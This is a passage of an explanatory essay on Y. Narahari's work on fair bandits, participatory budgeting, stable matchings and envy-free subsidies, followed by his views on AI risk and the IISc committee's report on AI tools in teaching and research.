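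The bound can take a long time to become constant. In the example the difference is 0.04, so the shop's ad leaves S when 0.3T reaches 5,000 ln T, at about 204,000 displays. From then on the bound is only 0.17 clicks. At 10,000 displays it is about 1,700 clicks, which is too high to be useful, because a website that showed only the shop's ad would lose just 280 clicks against the best fair policy. The actual loss may be much smaller than the bound, but the constant bound is of little use for a short campaign or for two ads that perform almost equally well.

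It also requires every worse arm to have a quota. An arm without one never leaves S, so the bound keeps growing with ln T. Patil and colleagues pointed out that if all worse arms have quotas, any learning algorithm whose estimates approach the true averages ends up with constant r-Regret. The result therefore depends more on the quotas than on UCB1.

### The simulations

Patil and colleagues mainly compared their algorithm with Learning with Fairness Guarantee (LFG), which Li, Liu and Ji published in 2019. LFG also guarantees minimum shares, but only on average and in the long run.

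Over a million rounds with ten arms, the new algorithm and LFG had similar r-Regret, but they differed in fairness. In a test with three arms, which had average rewards of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.4 and quotas of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.25, the new algorithm met its fairness guarantee throughout. Under LFG, the worst shortfall grew for more than 20,000 rounds before levelling off. Patil and colleagues also replaced UCB1 with Thompson sampling, another standard learning algorithm, which settled on the best arm faster.

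Another simulation measured the effect of the tolerance, α, with ten arms that each had a quota of 5%, or 50,000 of a million rounds. As α rose, the algorithm lost less reward, and past a certain point it did about as well as UCB1 without quotas. But the theory guarantees such a low loss here only when α is above about 39,000, which would cancel most of each arm's quota. The tolerance is useful for small adjustments, but it doesn't remove the conflict between fairness and reward.

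Patil and colleagues simulated all of these arms so that they could control the settings precisely. The results therefore support the theory but don't show how well the algorithm would perform on a real advertising platform.

### Who gets the protection

Patil and colleagues called the quota "exogenously specified" in their 2020 preprint, meaning that it comes from outside the algorithm. The proof holds equally well for a quota of 0.3, 0.03 or zero, so someone has to decide what share is fair.

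For a moral justification, they turned to the philosopher John Rawls, who asked what rules people would agree to behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own abilities or place in society. In the 2019 version, Patil and colleagues wrote that quotas ensure that no individual is starved of opportunities, "irrespective of her quality". This is a reasonable argument for having some minimum, but it doesn't establish how large that should be. Not everyone behind the veil would want a minimum, since an advertiser with an even chance of being the chain or the shop would expect 500 clicks without the quota and 440 with it. The quota acts as insurance, which appeals to people who worry about ending up as the shop.

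A bigger problem is that the guarantee protects arms rather than users. If the arms are ads, a housing ad with a quota of 0.3 gets its 3,000 displays, but all 3,000 could go to men. The women in the motivating example would be no better off. To protect them, a platform could run a separate copy of the algorithm for each group and give the housing ad a quota in each. Patil and colleagues noted that their model could be adapted to personalized feeds. But to run separate copies, the platform would have to sort its users by sex, and the lawsuit was about targeting ads by attributes such as sex.

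The guarantee counts rounds from the start, so an arm that was chosen often early on can be chosen rarely later. Patil and colleagues reported a simulation in which an arm with a quota of 1% got only nine of the 10,000 rounds between round 5,000 and round 15,000, when 1% would have been 100. The arm had received more than its share while the algorithm was still learning, so the quota did not require any more rounds for it until its overall share had fallen. Extra rounds last year would be little help to a job advertiser who needs applicants this month. Patil and colleagues left the design of an algorithm that spreads opportunities evenly over time to future work.

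An even spread of displays may not bring equal benefit. Ghalme addressed this problem in later work without Narahari, *Multi-agent Multi-armed Bandits with Minimum Reward Guarantee Fairness* (Manupriya, Himanshu and colleagues, 2025), which separates the arms from the people they affect. In one example, a television channel chooses what to broadcast. The programmes are the arms, and each age group gets its own reward from whatever is on. The channel guarantees each group a certain fraction of the reward it would get if its favourite programme were always on.

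The channel can't always keep such promises. If two groups each enjoy only one programme, and those programmes are different, the channel can't give both of them more than half of the airtime. Manupriya and colleagues proved that a fair policy always exists if the promised fractions add up to no more than one, because the channel can then give each group's favourite programme the promised share of airtime.

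Guaranteeing each group's reward is closer to what people care about than guaranteeing displays, but the guarantee is weaker. An algorithm can count displays from the first round, but it has to learn what each group enjoys before it can calculate how much reward each group is due. Manupriya and colleagues' algorithm keeps the total shortfall in reward over T rounds to about T<sup>3/4</sup>, so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero as T grows. They also proved that no algorithm can do better than about √T in the worst case. This rules out the kind of round-by-round guarantee that Patil and colleagues gave for displays.

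### Public budgets

In participatory budgeting, residents vote on which projects a public budget should fund. *Maxmin Participatory Budgeting* (Sreedurga, Bhardwaj and Narahari, 2022) studies the maxmin rule, which measures each voter's benefit as the total cost of the funded projects that the voter approved. The rule picks an affordable set of projects that makes the smallest benefit as large as possible. This priority for the worst-off voter is close to what Rawls thought people would choose behind the veil of ignorance.

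They gave the example of dividing $50 million between schools in three villages, X, Y and Z, with 10,000, 6,000 and 2,000 people. Each village votes only for its own schools. Village X proposes schools costing $10, $20, $20 and $60 million, Y proposes schools costing $14, $14 and $16 million, and Z proposes one costing $6 million. Maximizing total benefit would mean spending everything on X. An egalitarian choice would fund two schools in X for $30 million, one in Y for $14 million and the one in Z.

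The maxmin rule doesn't require that second school in X. Z can never get more than $6 million, so the smallest benefit is $6 million whether X gets one school or two, and leaving $20 million unspent satisfies the rule equally well. Sreedurga and colleagues acknowledged two related weaknesses: unusual voters can distort the result, and people who approve only cheap projects always seem badly off. They replied that unusual voters are usually absent from real elections, where many people cast identical ballots. In one 2018 vote in Warsaw, 3,482 voters cast only 16 different ballots.

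They proved that the rule is strongly NP-hard, so no one knows a method that is fast in every case. They also designed a fast approximate method, which first solves an easier version of the problem in which the city can fund fractions of projects. It then ranks the projects by how much money each received in that solution and funds them in that order until the next one would exceed the budget. On data from real elections, this method found the best possible result. The proven guarantee is weaker and covers only some kinds of election.

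### Stable matchings

Narang, Arpita Biswas and Narahari looked for fair matchings, such as those between students and colleges. A matching is stable if no student and college both prefer each other to a current match. There may be several stable matchings, and their outcomes can be very different for those involved. With two students and two colleges, one stable matching may give both students their first choice and both colleges their last, while another does the opposite.

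*On Achieving Leximin Fairness and Stability in Many-to-One Matchings* (2020) uses a rule called leximin to choose among stable matchings. Leximin makes the worst-off participant as well off as possible, then the second worst-off, and so on, which settles many of the ties that maxmin leaves. Narang, Biswas and Narahari found fast algorithms for cases in which all students rank the colleges in the same order and all colleges rank the students in the same order, with some further conditions on how much they value each other. Without common rankings, the problem is NP-hard in general. Common rankings are plausible where colleges rely on the same exam and students on the same league table, but less so where students care about distance or subject.

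### Paying to remove envy

If three employees all want one free shift, two of them will envy whoever gets it, but a bonus for the other two can make up for it. In *Achieving Envy-Freeness with Limited Subsidies under Dichotomous Valuations* (2022), Siddharth Barman, Krishna, Narahari and Soumyarup Sadhukhan asked how much money this takes in general. They called a division envy-free if each person values their own goods and payment together at least as much as anyone else's.

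They assumed that each extra item is worth either zero or one to a person, depending on what that person already has. For example, an employee might value a second shift only if it directly follows the first. Under this assumption, they proved that an envy-free division always exists in which each person receives a payment of either zero or one, and that a fast algorithm can find it. For n people, the payments total at most n − 1. No smaller bound is possible, because in the case of the three employees, one gets the shift and the other two each need a bonus worth one shift. The best earlier bound, which covered a much wider range of preferences, grew with n². Research on such wider cases continues, and *Subquadratic Subsidies for Nonnegative or Nonpositive Valuations* (2026) cites the 2022 result.

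In practice, an employer would have to know what a shift is worth in money, and the theorem assumes that a useful shift is worth the same to everyone. If one employee values it at 1,000 rupees and another at 3,000, a bonus of 1,000 won't remove the second employee's envy.

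## Views on the benefits, dangers and use of AI

Narahari's research on fairness deals with a few precisely defined harms. He has said much less in public about the dangers of AI as a whole. The main sources for his broader views are an interview from December 2024 and a report on AI tools that he and nine colleagues signed at the start of that year.

### The comparison with earlier technologies

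When CONNECT's interviewer raised the widespread concern about AI, Narahari said, "Every modern technology has dangers associated with benefits." He wanted people to get as much of the benefit as they can and do what is needed to prevent the dangers. He called AI's influence on almost every walk of life unprecedented, then added that he thought the same had been true of every modern technology. He described the lab's farming projects as one use of AI, but he didn't name a specific danger or a way to prevent one.

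He was also unsure whether to call AI a revolution. He said the change has been very gradual for people who work on language models, but guessed that 90 to 95% of people see a revolution. He did think AI was influencing almost every field at a dramatic pace.

The argument seems to be that people have gained a lot from earlier technologies while keeping the dangers under control, so they can do the same with AI. This is broadly right about the past, but control often came late. Cars had been on the roads for more than half a century before governments began to require seat belts. Many people died because of the delay, but governments could still fix the problem. Society can learn from accidents this way only if it can recover from them and has time to change the rules before the next one.

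In *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) argue that people will have time to adapt to AI. Factories took decades to benefit much from electricity because their owners first had to redesign them around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's economic effects to take decades too, since people and organisations change slowly. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues (2024) are much less confident that there will be time to adapt. They think AI could soon outperform people at many critical tasks and that a loss of control over autonomous systems could be irreversible, so they argue that people need to prepare well before the harm occurs.

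Narahari's remarks give some support to both sides. He thought AI resembled earlier technologies, but the speed that impressed him makes that comparison risky. Earlier technologies are a reasonable guide to harms that people can notice and correct, such as the skewed housing advertisements that motivated his bandit research, but a poor guide to irreversible harm.

### The IISc committee

On 21 August 2023, less than a year after the release of ChatGPT, the director of IISc set up a committee to study the benefits and challenges of AI tools in teaching. IISc lists Narahari as the committee's chair. The director also asked the committee to advise the faculty, collect good practices from elsewhere, look for innovative and ethical uses, and suggest how to keep assessments honest. The committee decided to cover research as well.

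*Emerging AI Tools for Education and Research* (Devarajan, Gadgil and colleagues, 2024) presented the results in January. The ten members signed in alphabetical order, so the report doesn't show which judgements were Narahari's.

The committee surveyed the faculty and received 97 replies. Of the respondents, 39% had not yet thought about which AI policy they would prefer for their own courses, 35% would sometimes encourage students to use AI, and 12% wanted to strongly disallow it. The question was pressing because half of the respondents based at least a fifth of the course grade on unsupervised work, such as homework and take-home exams. Some had already replaced take-home exams with in-class ones.

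Another 525 replies came from students, 53% of whom had used ChatGPT in their coursework. Most were willing to accept some limits:

| Rule students preferred | Coursework | Research papers |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted use | 26% | 21% |
| Use for specific tasks only, such as writing | 26% | 39% |
| Free use with acknowledgement | 40% | 33% |

People chose whether to reply, so those with an interest in AI may be overrepresented. One student suggested AI as a virtual friend to relieve anxiety. The committee thought this could be valuable, but wanted its effectiveness, risks and ethics examined first.

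### Why the committee rejected a ban

Devarajan and colleagues considered banning AI tools unwise because students would dislike a ban, the tools were easy to get, and the institute had no reliable way to detect their use. AI-writing detectors often flag honest work, and OpenAI had withdrawn its own because of low accuracy. Even a detector that wrongly flags only 2% of honest essays would produce about three false accusations per assignment in a class of 150 honest students.

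The committee saw more promise in watermarks. In one method, the model divides its vocabulary into a "green" and a "red" list before choosing each word, and makes the green words slightly more likely. The lists look random and keep changing, so readers don't notice the pattern, but software designed for the method can count the green words. If half the vocabulary is green each time, an ordinary text of 400 words would have about 200 green words, give or take 10 or so. A text with 280 would almost certainly be watermarked. Seven large AI companies had promised to watermark their models' output, and the committee hoped this would improve detection. But a student can weaken a watermark by rewriting the text, or avoid it by using a model without one.

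The committee also quoted ETH Zurich's argument that chess tournaments forbid computers because they would spoil the game, but scientists and engineers have always worked with the best tools available. This argument applies better to research than to homework. Homework is more like training for a sport, since the teacher usually knows the answer already and wants the student to practise. The committee itself warned of a "realistic danger" that "only the machines learn, not the students".

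The committee reassured worried teachers with much the same comparison that Narahari later made in the interview. Universities had adapted to search engines despite gloomy predictions, and mathematical software such as MATLAB had not discouraged work with pen and paper. Yet the same chapter calls the disruptive potential of AI tools in education "without any parallel". The second view seems closer to the truth for coursework, because a chatbot can supply the finished homework, while a search engine finds a page that the student still has to read and apply.

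### The proposed rules

The committee's default rule for coursework was that students may use AI if they acknowledge it. An instructor, department, division or degree programme could set a different rule, and the most specific one would apply. If a department encouraged AI but a course's instructor forbade it, students could not use it on that course.

For theses and research papers, Devarajan and colleagues proposed that the amount of disclosure should depend on how much the AI had done:

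| Use of AI | Disclosure |
|---|---|
| Improving the author's own grammar, spelling or clarity | None |
| Generating a few phrases or sentences | A footnote and a general note in the acknowledgements |
| Generating new text, images, tables or code | The use and its extent, in the methods or acknowledgements |
| Generating entire sections | The sections, tools and versions, the prompts, and any later editing |

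The committee also told students to get their advisers' approval before using AI in research. It told everyone to treat typing data into an AI tool as publishing it, unless they had strong reasons to trust the tool, because developers may use what people type to train later models.

Anyone who uses an AI tool remains wholly responsible for the accuracy of the result. This rule makes clear who is to blame for a mistake but doesn't make the mistake easier to find. For example, a student who needs AI to write a proof may be the person least able to spot a gap in it.

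Supervised and oral exams avoid some of these problems, but faculty members pointed out that short in-class exams leave no time for deep problems and that oral presentations are hard to arrange for classes of 50 to 100 or more students. One compromise was a supervised exam of four to eight hours, with textbooks allowed but no internet.

### Judgements that AI has overtaken

Students gave AI tools 3.9 out of 5 for making text more readable, but only 2.5 for solving problems. The committee's report contained evidence that the second rating was too low for GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model. In a graduate course on randomized algorithms, the median student scored 39 out of 60. On the same problems, ChatGPT scored 20, while GPT-4 scored 39 without hints and 48 with them. The instructors had written some of the problems themselves, and these were not on the internet. However, GPT-4 could get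 a question wrong after answering it correctly the first time. Many of the students who rated the tools had probably used only the weaker, free version of ChatGPT.

Both the rating and the test are now badly out of date. Devarajan and colleagues had mentioned matrix multiplication as a problem on which AI had helped to improve known results. In October 2026, OpenAI published a method that multiplies two very large n-by-n matrices in about n<sup>2.25</sup> arithmetic operations, compared with about n<sup>3</sup> for the textbook method. Outside researchers have since proved that result again. In November, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that no method can do fundamentally better, as Andreas Maier reported in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026).

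The committee's proposal that the student handbook forbid the use of AI for "generating novel results or interpretations" also looks dated now, because it would rule out a proof like this one. The proposed ban was also hard to reconcile with the committee's own advice that AI can help researchers come up with ideas and analyse data, since the line between analysis and interpretation is hard to draw.

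Most of the committee's wording reappears in IISc's *Student Information Handbook and Scheme of Instructions* (2025) for undergraduates in 2025–26. Students must acknowledge AI tools as they would other sources, disclose any use beyond word processing, and keep confidential information out of open tools. But the handbook omits the ban on novel results and allows AI in research with the approval of "RS", presumably the research supervisor, provided that students are cautious and acknowledge it. This is a sensible change, though it leaves a lot to each supervisor's judgment.

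The committee was hopeful about watermarks but more cautious in some of its other expectations about technology. It was sure that teachers would remain in charge of the classroom and that AI would not produce meaningful course content, although it expected AI to do more tutoring and grading. It hoped for tools that work well in Indian languages, and warned that free tools could become too expensive or disappear. It recommended reviewing the policy every year because the field was moving so fast.

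### Teaching with AI and about it

Narahari taught Algorithms and Programming to undergraduates in 2022, 2023 and 2024 with Viraj Kumar, who also served on the committee. He told CONNECT that AI tools now write "fantastic code, which is almost flawless", and that he and Kumar had decided to encourage students to use them. The course still teaches all the foundations, and students may use AI for only some programming assignments.

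In a third kind of exercise, students receive a program written by GPT-4 that contains a subtle flaw, and have to work out whether it is correct for every possible input. For example, a program meant to find the largest number in a list might start with zero and replace it whenever it reaches a bigger number. It correctly gives 8 for the list 3, 8, 5, and a student who tries only positive numbers will not notice the flaw. For the list −4, −2, it gives zero, which isn't in the list.

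Devarajan and colleagues explained that ordinary assignments were no longer enough. They cited a study in which GitHub Copilot, an AI programming assistant, solved about half of typical introductory tasks when given only the question, and about 80% when given a more detailed description of the steps. A working program is therefore no longer proof that a student understands it, so the committee suggested instead testing whether students can criticise AI's work. As models improve, they will make fewer mistakes for students to find, but teachers can add mistakes deliberately.

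The committee also mentioned research in which less experienced programmers used Copilot more effectively than experienced ones, but said that IISc's experience in its introductory course UENG 101 (Algorithms and Programming) contradicted this. The committee gave no figures, so the evidence is weak, but it does suggest a reason to keep teaching the foundations.

Narahari's other course on the subject, Topics in AI for Social Good, began in August 2021. The syllabus in IISc's *Scheme of Instruction* (2021) covers the stages of a project, from defining the problem and learning about the field to collecting data, designing an algorithm, testing a prototype and putting it into use. Each week had two hours of lectures and two three-hour laboratory sessions. Students had to have taken at least two courses from a list that included machine learning and game theory.

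The case studies ranged from crop prices and wildlife conservation to the courts. On pandemics, students looked at diagnosis, lockdowns, testing, vaccination and incentives for people to cooperate. The syllabus lists scalability, explainability, fairness and ethics as key requirements for such systems. Narahari takes a similar approach in his own research, where he treats a possible harm as a problem to address in the design.

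### His public record on AI risk

The Game Theory Lab's *Invited Talks in India* has 15 entries dated between January 2025 and April 2026. Ten are about farming, including one in April 2026 on a system of several language models that advises farmers. The others include a talk on using cooperative game theory to explain AI's decisions and one on AI tools in education and research. The talk on AI tools is dated December 2025 but appears among talks from late 2024, so the year may be a mistake.

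None of the talk titles mentions regulation, catastrophic risk or alignment, which is the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Narahari didn't discuss these subjects in the CONNECT interview either, and there appears to be no public statement by him about them, so his views are unknown. The titles reveal little of what he said in the talks, however, and he may have firm opinions on subjects he has never given a talk about.
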